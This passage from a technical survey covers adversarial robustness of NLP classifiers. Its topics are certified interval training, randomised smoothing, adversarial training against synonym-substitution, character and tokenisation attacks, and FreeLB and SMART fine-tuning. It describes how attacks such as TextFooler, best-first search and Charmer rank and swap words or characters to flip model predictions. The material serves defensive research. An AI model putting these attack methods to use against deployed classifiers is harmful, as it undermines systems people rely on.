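The bound comes from an ordinary forward calculation, so backpropagation works as usual. An epoch takes two to four times as long as it does in normal training.

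Training on the bound also makes it tighter, because it pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow. For a normally trained convolutional network (CNN), the bound certified only 0.1% of IMDB reviews. Much of the tightening happens in a learned layer that transforms each word's pretrained vector before the box is computed. This layer can move the vectors of a word and its substitutes closer together, so that they fit in a smaller box. Without that layer, or with the box computed before it, no CNN exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on development data.

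The full problem is hard to optimise from a random start, so Jia and colleagues raised the difficulty gradually. They shrank each box towards the original word's vector, to a fraction $\epsilon$ of its full size, so $\epsilon$ is not a radius here. Over 20 to 50 epochs they raised $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1 and $\kappa$ from 0 to its final value (0.8 on IMDB and 0.5 on SNLI), then continued training with both fixed.

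Only the gradual increase in $\epsilon$ proved useful. Certified accuracy on IMDB development data fell from 72.5% to 67.6% for the CNN and from 62.5% to 43.7% for the LSTM when $\epsilon$ was fixed at 1 from the start and only $\kappa$ rose. When $\kappa$ was fixed and only $\epsilon$ rose, accuracy improved slightly, to 74.5% for the CNN and 63.0% for the LSTM.

### Accuracy under attack and its price

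Jia and colleagues tested on 1,000 IMDB reviews and on SNLI, a task in which the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI the attacker could change only the second sentence. The attack was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines a population of candidate texts. True robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under this attack. The table gives both limits in per cent.

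| Task and model | Normal training, attacked | Augmentation, attacked | Certified training, attacked | Certified training, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6 | 34.6 | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| IMDB, CNN | 7.9 | 35.2 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 | 33.0 | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5 | 68.5 | 75.0 | 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention model | 40.3 | 70.8 | 73.7 | 72.4 |

After certified training, the two limits are almost equal, so even a perfect attack could lower the CNN's 75.0% accuracy by less than one percentage point. Proving this for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

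On SNLI, augmentation came within a few points of certified training. SNLI sentences are much shorter than film reviews, so there are fewer combinations of substitutions for random sampling to miss. But the bound could certify at most 7.7% of SNLI inputs for the augmented models, so a stronger attack might widen the gap. Jia and colleagues did not compare certified training with training on substitutions found by an attack, because running a search at every training step would have been too slow.

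When the attack succeeded after certified training, it changed only a couple of words, whereas it often needed many changes to succeed against the other models. Most of the remaining errors were on reviews where the model had been unsure before the attack. It had initially been more than 70% confident in the correct label for only 14% of its errors, compared with 92% for the normally trained model.

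Training for provable robustness lowers accuracy on unaltered text (clean accuracy). Jia and colleagues report this drop for the CNN on IMDB and the bag-of-words model on SNLI. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) list clean accuracies for interval-trained CNNs and bidirectional LSTMs on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, a ten-class topic task.

| Task and model | Clean accuracy, normal training (%) | Clean accuracy, certified training (%) | Reported by |
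|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 89 | 81 | Jia and colleagues |
| SNLI, bag of words | 83 | 79 | Jia and colleagues |
| IMDB, CNN | 89.7 | 81.7 | Bouri and colleagues |
| IMDB, LSTM | 89.1 | 77.6 | Bouri and colleagues |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 72.6 | 63.1 | Bouri and colleagues |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 74.7 | 54.3 | Bouri and colleagues |

The LSTM loses more clean accuracy than the CNN on both tasks, including 20 points on Yahoo! Answers. On IMDB, the CNN loses 8 points of clean accuracy but gains about 40 points under attack compared with augmentation, which is worthwhile if attacks are likely. On SNLI, the bag-of-words model loses 4 points of clean accuracy and gains 6.5 under attack.

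The certified CNN classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, a lower share than the normal model got right on new reviews, so overfitting doesn't explain its lower accuracy. Making the network deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might.

### Long sequences and the memory test

The product in the worked example was too wide because interval arithmetic forgets that one word determines both factors. An LSTM repeats this mistake at every position. Its memory cell follows

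$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, $f_t$ and $i_t$ are gates and $g_t$ is the proposed new content. The gates depend on the current word and on the previous state, and the limits on that state are already too wide. The calculation nevertheless treats all four quantities as free to take their worst values independently. If each word widened the intervals by just 5%, they would grow more than 100,000-fold over an average IMDB review of 239 words. In practice, the gates and tanh functions cap the outputs, so the interval fills the whole possible range and becomes useless. A CNN combines only a few adjacent words at a time before averaging, which keeps the chain of operations short.

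Certified training can discourage this growth, but it might do so by making the LSTM forget earlier words. Jia and colleagues tested this with an artificial task in which the model reads a sequence of 3 to 10 words from left to right and decides whether the first and last words are the same. The attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. A bag-of-words model can't solve this task because the answer depends on position. After training on 4,000 random sequences, the LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 new ones.

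It did so only with a larger LSTM, with 300-dimensional states, and a gradual schedule. The model trained for 50 epochs on the normal loss alone, then for 50 more while $\epsilon$ rose to 1 and $\kappa$ to 0.5, and then for 17 at those values. Without the initial phase, training got stuck in poor solutions.

The test shows that a certifiable LSTM can retain information, but the task is easier than classifying a film review. The changeable words are irrelevant to the answer, so the network can learn to close its input gate to them and keep their uncertainty out of memory. In a review, the words an attacker may change often carry the sentiment, and the network has to process hundreds of positions.

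### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the listed replacements, not inserted or deleted words, paraphrases or typing errors. Jia and colleagues thought interval bounds could in principle handle typing errors, although these allow more variants per word. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) fills part of this gap with guarantees for a limited edit distance, which counts insertions and deletions as well as replacements.

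Some protection seems to extend to other synonym lists. In the comparison by Bouri and colleagues, the interval-trained CNN kept about 76% accuracy on IMDB under each of three attacks that draw their replacements from different sources. This accuracy was measured only against those attacks and is not a proven guarantee.

The lists also include poor substitutes. In altered reviews that Jia and colleagues print, "worst" becomes "toughest", "incredible" becomes "unthinkable" and "most horrible" becomes "greatest horrifying". A reader can usually still guess the sentiment from the rest of the review. But when a replacement does change the meaning, certification still requires the model's prediction to stay the same. This may explain some of the lost clean accuracy, since a model that must treat "worst" and "toughest" alike can make less use of "worst".

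### Later methods for LSTMs and transformers

Bouri and colleagues report the newest figures for LSTMs. Their method penalises large first and second derivatives of the network's output, extending a first-derivative penalty from *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025). On IMDB, their bidirectional LSTM had 88.4% clean accuracy, less than a point below normal training. Under three attacks, it still correctly classified between 85.6% and 92.4% of the reviews it had classified correctly before the attack, or roughly 76% to 82% of all reviews. They call these results certified robust accuracy, but the figures measure accuracy under specific attacks. The derivative penalty covers only the last LSTM cell in each direction, so it doesn't bound the effect of changes throughout a review. The results are good evidence of resistance to these attacks,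 but they aren't comparable with the 63.0% that Jia and colleagues proved.

Transformers are harder to certify because they stack many attention layers. Each layer computes a word's new vector as a weighted average of other words' vectors, and the weights depend on products of vectors that may all be uncertain. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found interval bounds unusable on BERT, a pretrained transformer, because the bounds widen exponentially with depth. Its own method certified 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp reviews.

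Tighter methods bound each product by a plane instead of a constant, which preserves some of the connection between the factors. For a product $qk$ with $q$ in $[\ell_q, u_q]$ and $k$ in $[\ell_k, u_k]$, there are two such upper bounds:

$$qk \le u_k q + \ell_q k - \ell_q u_k, \qquad qk \le \ell_k q + u_q k - u_q \ell_k$$

In the gate example, the first plane gives 0.16 for "good" and 0.46 for "fine", so it lowers the limit from 0.72 to 0.46. A weighted average of the two planes is also a valid bound, and the best average lowers the limit to 0.31. The true maximum is 0.16.

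In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) search for the best average at every product in the attention layers. On six-layer transformers, they certified regions up to 3.6 times as large as those certified by an earlier method that always used the first plane, and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model, up to about 2.7 times as large. However, each guarantee covers a region around a single word's vector, whereas Jia and colleagues let every word change at once.

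Part of the difficulty comes from the boxes themselves. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, studied a single attention head, the unit that computes one such weighted average. Finding its exact worst case is NP-hard when the vectors may lie anywhere in boxes, so no fast general algorithm is likely to exist. For a list of replacement tokens, the exact answer is easy to compute. To see why, fix the word that is doing the attending, and let $s_j$ be the attention score of word $j$ and $h_j$ the value it contributes. The head's output exceeds a threshold $t$ exactly when

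$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - t) > 0$$

Each word has its own term in this sum, so one can pick the worst replacement for each word separately, then raise $t$ until the sum reaches zero. Repeating this for every replacement of the attending word covers the whole list. Ataei tested certificates on individual attention heads of GPT-2 small, under continuous changes to the vectors. They were typically four to twenty times tighter than linear bounds, which add up worst cases that cannot all occur together. Ataei reports no comparable result for a whole model.

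For large language models, the usual alternative is randomised smoothing, which needs no access to the model's internals. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote, so an attacker's change affects only the copies that retain it. The guarantee holds with high probability, but only for the voting procedure, which may be less accurate than the original model. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) measured this loss for a classifier of text and images. Accuracy fell from 100% to 75.7% when smoothing replaced tokens anywhere in the text at a corruption rate of 0.1, and to 3.8% at a rate of 0.5. It was still 88.8% at a rate of 0.5 when smoothing altered only an added suffix.

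Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, try to limit the damage by filling the gaps with similar words and discarding copies whose meaning has drifted. If each copy keeps $s$ of $n$ words and the attacker changes $d$, the share of copies that retain a changed word is at most

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

If each copy keeps three of ten words, changing one word can affect 30% of the copies. Changing two can affect 53%, which is enough to overturn even a unanimous vote between two classes. The certified guarantees are correspondingly small. For ChatGPT-3.5, they covered an average of 1.58 changed words on short film reviews, 3.51 on news articles and 1.16 on school mathematics problems. All of these inputs had first been cut down to their most informative words by a language model.

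Even these figures need some caution, because the proof assumes that two texts produce identical copies whenever the retained words are the same. The method fills each gap with a synonym of the removed word, so an attacker who changes that word may also change the filler and violate the assumption.

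## Training on searched word, character and token changes

Another method is to search for a damaging altered text and train on it. This is more direct than certified training, which limits the loss on the worst altered text without finding that text. Jia and colleagues considered searching at every training step too slow, but by 2021 researchers were trying it on BERT and similar models. The method gives no guarantee, and its effect depends on which changes the search may make and how often it runs.

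### How the search works

Suppose a model correctly classifies a film review as positive. The search ranks the words by their influence on that prediction and tries replacements for the most influential one. It discards replacements that seem to change the meaning and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label. It then repeats these steps for the next word in the ranking until the prediction flips or the search runs out of words or time.

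TextFooler, a 2019 attack by Di Jin and colleagues, ranks words by deleting each one in turn and running the model on the rest. A long review can need hundreds of runs before the attack has replaced anything. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, get the whole ranking from one forward and one backward pass. Their score for word $w_i$ is the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient with respect to its embedding $e_i$:

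$$I(w_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1$$

A gradient approximates the effect of small changes only, but this matters less here because the search uses the gradient only to decide the order in which it visits the words. It still tests each replacement by running the model.

TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack BERT on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Gradient ranking cut the time to 8,760 seconds, and a smaller model for comparing sentence meanings cut it to 5,988. Even at six seconds a review, one pass over Yoo and Qi's 20,000 training reviews would take 33 hours on the same hardware. They therefore stop generating altered texts once the number reaches 20% of the training set. Of the shares they tried on IMDB, 20% gave the most robust model, though the differences were small.

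A search that always continues from the best replacement so far can get stuck. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, give an example in which the best first replacement lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.60, but no further replacement then fools the model. The second best lowers it only to 0.65, but can lead to texts at 0.45 and 0.40, which do fool the model. Their best-first search keeps the texts it has tried in a list sorted by this probability, so it can return to an earlier text when further replacements stop lowering the probability.

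It also saves time by masking each replaceable word in turn to find the one that matters most, then trying synonyms only for that word. An average IMDB review has 97 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, so one step takes about 101 runs of the model instead of 350.

Word replacements chosen without a search do little harm. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021), replacing words in Yelp reviews at random lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 94.7% to 94.5%, while using a search to pick the replacements lowered it to 33.2%.

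Kuleshov and colleagues attribute this weakness to spurious correlations. A large vocabulary contains many rare words, and some appear mostly in negative reviews by chance. If 10,000 neutral words each occur in five training reviews, and half of all reviews are negative, about 310 of these words will occur only in negative ones. The model learns to treat them as signs of a negative review, and the search finds them. Training on altered texts puts such words into reviews of both kinds, which presumably weakens the correlation.

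The problem also occurs outside language. Kuleshov and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise mouse genes, then replaced codons, the three-letter units of DNA, with others that encode the same protein. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 8.9%. Training with the embedding perturbations of Miyato and colleagues raised accuracy on the altered sequences to 33.9% and left clean accuracy unchanged.

### Attacking a fixed model or the current one

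In offline training, one trains a model, attacks it once on every training text, and trains a new model on the original and altered texts. In online training, the search attacks the current model at each step. Ivgi and Berant fill half of every batch with texts altered in this way. Yoo and Qi use an intermediate schedule, with one ordinary epoch followed by three more, and generate new altered texts before each of those three.

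Ivgi and Berant compared offline and online training on IMDB, SST-2 and BoolQ. SST-2 consists of single sentences from film reviews. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and the attacker may change only the paragraph. Ivgi and Berant used BERT for the reviews and RoBERTa, a similar but more thoroughly pretrained model, for BoolQ. The attacker could replace up to 10% of the words with synonyms from a list. For a comparison that takes little compute, they also trained on random synonym replacements.

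In the table, adversarial accuracy is the percentage of texts that the model classified correctly under both TextFooler and best-first search. Training time is relative to ordinary training.

| Altered texts used in training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Time, IMDB | Time, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 random variant per text | 83.5 | 50.3 | 52.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
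| 12 random variants per text | 84.2 | 60.1 | 63.0 | 11.5 | 13.2 |
| Offline, TextFooler | 83.5 | 49.0 | 61.5 | 56.1 | 8.6 |
| Offline, best-first search | 84.6 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| Online, worst of 1,000 random variants | 84.9 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 249.3 | 280.4 |
| Online, TextFooler | 84.0 | 67.4 | 65.3 | 58.0 | 28.1 |
| Online, best-first search | 85.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 | 270.7 | 215.9 |

With this training, clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on SST-2, stayed level or rose slightly on IMDB, and rose on BoolQ from 84.5% to between 85.6% and 86.5%.

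Ivgi and Berant conclude that the usual offline method is misguided, because random variants do as well with much less computation. On IMDB, training with twelve random variants per review beat training with one variant found by best-first search, and took about a fifth of the time. When only one variant was used, a searched one helped more than a random one on all three tasks, by 10 points on BoolQ. Random variants are more efficient because one can make a dozen of them without running the model.

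The largest gain came from attacking the current model. On IMDB, the same best-first search gave 54.3% offline and 78.9% online. Offline examples exploit the weaknesses of an earlier model, which the current model may not share. Online training also supplies a new altered text each time it revisits a review, so some of the gain may come from greater variety. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

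Online training is slow. A 270-fold slowdown turns an hour of training into eleven days. TextFooler is often a reasonable compromise, since on BoolQ it came within 3.4 points of best-first search in about an eighth of the time.

A weak search in training can also make a model look more robust than it is. After offline training with TextFooler, BERT's accuracy on IMDB rose from 70.2% to 77.5% under TextFooler, but only from 49.9% to 52.5% under best-first search. Under an attack that tries random variants, it fell from 73.1% to 67.7%. Online training with best-first search did better, with 81.9% accuracy under a genetic attack not used in training, compared with 54.1% for ordinary training. All these attacks use the same synonym lists, so the result shows robustness to other search methods, which is easier to achieve than robustness to other kinds of changes.

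### Replacements that change the label

These searches assume that a replacement leaves the correct label unchanged. Ivgi and Berant found many replacements allowed by TextFooler that change it. In one review, replacing "compelling" with "unconvincing" produced "it proves quite unconvincing as an intense, brooding character study". The altered sentence is negative, but it would keep its positive label in training.

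A search makes such errors more common because it looks for the replacement that most lowers the probability of the original label. If the model classifies the text accurately, a word that reverses the meaning will lower that probability sharply. Training then penalises the model for classifying the new text correctly.

Ivgi and Berant therefore tightened the filter. They rejected replacements that changed the part of speech, made the text more than 25% less predictable to the language model GPT-2 (measured by perplexity), or changed the text's meaning too much, as measured by a sentence encoder. They then asked 25 graduate students to label original and altered texts. The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent.

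| Texts labelled | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 97.0 | 98.0 | 89.0 |
| With random replacements | 96.0 | 98.0 | 91.5 |
| With replacements found by best-first search | 94.4 | 96.0 | 83.5 |

People made somewhat more mistakes on searched texts than on random ones, although both used replacements from the same filtered lists. The differences are uncertain because each task had only 50 to 100 texts, but they are in the direction we would expect if searches favour replacements that change the label.

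Yoo and Qi tested two sources of replacements with otherwise identical training. Their main method, A2T, takes synonyms from word vectors that keep antonyms apart, as Jia and colleagues did. A2T-MLM takes replacements from a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it. The table shows how each method changed accuracy on unaltered text, in percentage points relative to ordinary training. MNLI is an inference task like SNLI.

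| Trained on | Tested on | BERT, A2T | BERT, A2T-MLM | RoBERTa, A2T | RoBERTa, A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | IMDB | +0.52 | −0.92 | +0.31 | −0.55 |
| IMDB | Yelp | +0.37 | −1.46 | +0.32 | +0.39 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Rotten Tomatoes | +0.21 | −1.60 | +0.51 | −1.03 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | −2.15 | −5.28 | +0.03 | −0.49 |
| Yelp | Yelp | +0.34 | −0.49 | +0.19 | −0.42 |
| Yelp | IMDB | +0.93 | −3.30 | −0.08 | −1.50 |
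| SNLI | SNLI | −0.13 | −2.42 | −0.40 | −3.00 |
| SNLI | MNLI | +0.45 | −2.41 | +0.22 | −2.84 |

Synonym lists raised clean accuracy in six of eight cases on test texts from the same dataset, and in six of eight on texts from a different one. The clear exception is BERT trained on Rotten Tomatoes, which lost two points on Yelp. The gains are small. On Rotten Tomatoes, 0.21 points is about two snippets in a test set of 1,000. Back-translation adds about as many new texts by translating the originals into German and back, but A2T beat it in six of eight cases within the same dataset, so extra data alone doesn't seem to explain the gains.

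Training on replacements from a masked language model lowered clean accuracy in 15 of the 16 comparisons. Yoo and Qi think this is because the language model proposes words that are likely in the context, whatever they mean. In "the acting was wonderful", both "superb" and "terrible" could replace "wonderful", and a search for the most damaging word will select "terrible". Yoo and Qi's filters for part of speech and sentence similarity evidently don't catch enough of these cases.

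They also find a hint of label changes in the attack results. RoBERTa is more accurate than BERT, yet the masked-language-model attack succeeded against it more often, for example on 81.5% of IMDB reviews compared with 76.6% for BERT. If the attack changes a text's true label, the more accurate model is more likely to change its prediction to match, which counts as a successful attack. BERT more often keeps the old label and so appears robust. This evidence is indirect because it is based on attack success rates, not a count of changed labels.

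Label changes can't explain every loss of clean accuracy. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) trained LSTM and convolutional classifiers on IMDB and on AG's News, a set of short news articles in four classes. Their attack finds the nearest point at which the classifier's prediction would change and picks the synonym that moves the text's vector furthest in that direction. Before adversarial training, the attack changed the LSTM's prediction on 99% of the IMDB reviews it had classified correctly, while replacing 3% of the words. Replacing "tedious" with "wordy" was enough to change one review's classification from negative to positive.

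Meng and Wattenhofer then continued training on the original texts and the successful attacks generated in each epoch. The attack succeeded less and less often on both datasets. Clean accuracy gradually declined on IMDB but not on AG's News.

Changed labels don't seem to explain why clean accuracy fell on IMDB but not on AG's News, because the altered AG's News texts had more doubtful labels. Human readers classified 90% of the altered IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92% of the originals. On AG's News, where the attack replaced about 15% of the words, their accuracy fell from 90% to 81%. However, AG's News has almost five times as many training texts, which may have reduced the effect of mislabeled ones, but no experiment tests this. Meng and Wattenhofer compare the IMDB result to the trade-off between robustness and accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues described for images.

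### Characters, words and the limits of transfer

Robustness to one list of synonyms carries over unevenly to others. Yoo and Qi attacked their models with TextFooler and three other attacks, two of which take synonyms from different dictionaries. Training lowered the attack success rate in 59 of 64 cases, but often only slightly. On SNLI, A2T training cut the A2T attack's success rate against BERT from 53.3% to 15.6%. TextFooler, which uses a different similarity check and a slower ranking, still succeeded 92.2% of the time, down from 97.5%. Robustness transferred better on IMDB, where TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 66.0%.

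*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found almost no transfer between words and characters. Its attack, Charmer, inserts, deletes or replaces single characters. Charmer first tests every position in the text, including the gaps between characters, by putting a space there and measuring the loss. At the 20 most sensitive positions, it tries every available character and keeps the change that raises the loss most. A reader can usually still understand a text with one wrong character, so the attack is less likely to change the label.

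They trained BERT on SST-2 with one-character changes from Charmer or with word replacements from TextGrad, an attack that uses gradients to choose tokens. Both kinds of training penalised differences between the model's predictions for the original and altered text. The table gives clean accuracy and the success rates of two attacks, in per cent. A lower success rate means a more robust model.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of one-character changes | Success of word replacements (TextFooler) |
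|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.43 | 64.02 | 95.16 |
| On Charmer's character changes | 87.20 | 20.34 | 95.17 |
| On TextGrad's word replacements | 80.94 | 67.34 | 71.36 |

Training on character changes gave strong protection against character changes and none against word replacements. Of all inputs, including those misclassified from the start, the Charmer-trained model got about 69% right under the character attack, compared with 33% for the standard model. Under TextFooler, which replaces words, both models got about 4% right.

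Training on word replacements gave moderate protection against TextFooler, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues say it made the model more vulnerable to character changes. The character attack's success rate rose by 3.3 points, which may be chance because the standard deviation between training runs was 4.9. The loss of clean accuracy is a more certain drawback, and because of it the TextGrad-trained model got only about 26% of all inputs right under that attack.

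They describe the effect of character-level training on clean accuracy as minimal, although the table shows a five-point loss. Some of that loss may not come from the method, because the standard model's figures match those they report for a publicly available BERT, while they trained the other models themselves for a single epoch. The two adversarially trained models are easier to compare with each other, and the word-level model's clean accuracy is six points lower than the character-level model's.

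Altered labels may again be part of the reason. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that, according to the TextGrad paper, 56.5% of the method's attacks changed the meaning of the sentence. In training with TextGrad, clean accuracy rose for about the first 400 steps and then declined, while it kept rising with Charmer.

Another defence leaves the model unchanged and corrects typing errors before the text reaches it. Such defences can depend heavily on the limits they assume for the attacker. A method that gives similarly spelled words the same encoding held the Charmer attack's success rate to 0.96% under five rules, such as leaving the first and last letters of a word unchanged. Removing only the rule that restricted Charmer to lower-case English letters raised its success rate to 98.09%.

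### Different splits of the same text

A tokeniser usually splits a misspelled word into several pieces that are unfamiliar to the transformer, because it has no single token for the misspelling. An attacker with direct access to the token input can produce unfamiliar pieces without changing a letter. For example, "revolution" might be a single token, but the sequence "re", "v", "ol", "ution" spells the same word, and so do its ten separate letters (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*). Ordinary training uses only the standard split.

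The attack starts from the standard split of the text into tokens and repeatedly makes the small change to that split that most favours a wrong answer over the right one. It needs no filter for meaning because the text stays the same.

Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words, such as which of four words ends in "o". After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was 94% on the standard split into tokens and 6.1% under attack. They then fine-tuned the same model on random splits, chosen with equal probability from all those with a set number of changes. Accuracy under attack rose to 69.6%, with no loss on the standard split. This isn't adversarial training, since the splits were not chosen by a search. The finished model takes no extra compute to run.

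The spelling task probably makes the method look more effective than it would on other tasks. Splitting a word exposes its letters, so random splits also help the model answer the question. A model fine-tuned on completely random splits scored six points higher on random splits than on the standard one. On general benchmarks, which don't test spelling, a larger Llama model with no fine-tuning lost only 2 to 7 points when Steger and colleagues split the questions at random, so training has less accuracy to recover. The gains were also smaller for a model with 50 million parameters. On a second set of spelling tasks, that model scored 62% on the standard split and 7% under attack after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 74% and 43% after fine-tuning on random splits. The 43% fell to 38% when the attack started from a random split.

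In the small model, using random splits from the start of pretraining worsened perplexity on normally split text from 30 to 53 and lowered the score on a set of school science questions by nearly five points. Fine-tuning avoids most of this problem, because one can split the question at random and keep the answer in its standard form.

### When random variation is enough

Random splits worked well without a search, but random synonyms fell far short of online search on IMDB, partly because IMDB reviews have far more variants than SST-2 texts. An SST-2 text has only about 28 allowed variants on average, so twelve random ones cover much of the set, and training on them came within about a point of online best-first search. An IMDB review has around $10^{64}$ variants, and using twelve random ones per review instead of eight did not help (60.1% versus 60.9%). Online search was almost 19 points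 better.

But the number of ways to split a text also grows exponentially with its length, so size can't be the whole explanation. A likely reason for the difference is that a model that has learned to put a word together from its pieces can do so for splits it has never seen. Knowledge of synonyms doesn't generalize this way, because learning that "film" can replace "movie" doesn't help a model with "tedious" and "wordy".

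Measuring accuracy under random changes before any robust training gives an early indication of whether random examples will contain enough errors to learn from. Random splits lowered the Llama model's accuracy by 29.8 points, so random training examples contained plenty of errors. Random word replacements lowered the accuracy of Kuleshov and colleagues' LSTM by 0.2 points. A model learns little from most random examples of that kind, and finding the ones it gets wrong takes a search or a great many samples.

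The random procedure must also be able to produce the changes an attacker would use. An earlier method, StochasTok, splits tokens in two, then splits the parts again. It can't turn "revolution" into "re", "vol", "ution", because neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues compared versions of the method to see whether it mattered more to produce all splits or to choose evenly among them. All versions did equally well against an attack limited to small changes from the standard split. When the attack could make larger changes or started from a random split, the versions that could produce more splits were more robust, and choosing more evenly among the same splits made no significant difference.

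## Fine-tuning BERT-type models with multi-step embedding perturbations

BERT and RoBERTa are transformer encoders, which turn each token of a text into a vector that depends on the whole text. They are first trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, then fine-tuned on a smaller labelled dataset for one task. From 2019, researchers applied the embedding perturbations of Miyato and colleagues during fine-tuning, often computing each perturbation in several steps instead of one. Clean accuracy usually rose, mainly on small datasets. Robustness to replaced words depended on how far the perturbations could move the embeddings from those of the original text.

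### FreeLB

PGD runs $K$ forward and backward passes to find a perturbation and one more to train on it. The first $K$ passes could also supply gradients for the model's parameters at almost no extra cost, but PGD doesn't use them. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, put them to work. For a text with embeddings $X$, their algorithm goes as follows:

1. Draw a random starting perturbation $\delta_0$. Each of its $N$ entries lies between $-\epsilon/\sqrt{N}$ and $\epsilon/\sqrt{N}$, so its length is typically about $0.58\,\epsilon$.
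2. Run one forward and backward pass at the perturbed point. Keep the gradient for the parameters and the gradient for the perturbation.
3. Move the perturbation a distance $\alpha$ along its gradient, and shrink it back to length $\epsilon$ if it has become longer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been $K$ passes, then update the parameters once with the average of the $K$ parameter gradients.

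With learning rate $\tau$, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\tau}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L(\theta, X+\delta_t, y)$$

A FreeLB update takes $K$ passes, compared with $K+1$ for PGD and one for ordinary training. At $K=3$, FreeLB uses a quarter less computation than PGD, but still about three times as much as ordinary fine-tuning. The larger difference from PGD is that FreeLB trains the model on $K$ perturbed versions of each text, at different distances from the original, while PGD uses only the last one.

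The sum stops at $\delta_{K-1}$, so the model never trains on the result of the final step. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues used two or three steps on their main benchmark. With two steps, half of the gradient comes from the random start and half from a point one step away. Random noise alone produced a good part of the gain in the LSTM experiments. It may do the same here, but Zhu, Cheng and colleagues didn't include a noise-only model in their comparisons.

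FreeLB also keeps the same units dropped throughout the $K$ passes when dropout is on, as many people leave it when they fine-tune RoBERTa. If the dropped units changed, each pass would run a different network, and a perturbation computed for one would be a poor attack on the next. Changing them between passes lowered the median score on RTE, a small inference task, from 88.1 to 87.1.

### SMART

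Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, started from the problem of overfitting. A model with hundreds of millions of parameters can easily fit a few thousand labelled texts and lose what it learned in pretraining. They added two penalties to the ordinary loss:

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_{\lVert \tilde x_i-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell_s\big(f(\tilde x_i;\theta),f(x_i;\theta)\big) \;+\; \mu\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_s\big(f(x_i;\theta),f(x_i;\bar\theta)\big)$$

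Here $x_i$ is the embeddings of text $i$, $f$ gives the model's predicted probabilities, and $\ell_s$ is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The first penalty is close to the one in virtual adversarial training. SMART computes it with one inner step and a radius of 0.00001 per coordinate.

The second penalty limits how much each update changes the model's predictions, without directly limiting changes to the weights. It compares the current predictions on unaltered text with those made using $\bar\theta$, a running average of the model's earlier parameters.

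### Gains on GLUE

GLUE is a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, including inference, paraphrase detection and sentiment. The table gives development-set results for RoBERTa-large on eight of them. The scores are accuracies in per cent, except for CoLA and STS-B, where they are correlations multiplied by 100.

| Task | Training examples | Ordinary | PGD | FreeLB | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
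| MNLI | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | 94.7 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 95.6 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 96.9 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 71.1 | 70.6 |
| STS-B | 7,000 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 92.8 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 89.2 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 86.6 | 87.4 | 88.1 | 92.0 |

In the MRPC row, Jiang and colleagues report that SMART improves the score from 90.9 to 92.1, but 92.1 is an F1 score, and Zhu, Cheng and colleagues label the 90.9 baseline as accuracy. Measured by accuracy, SMART scores below the ordinary model.

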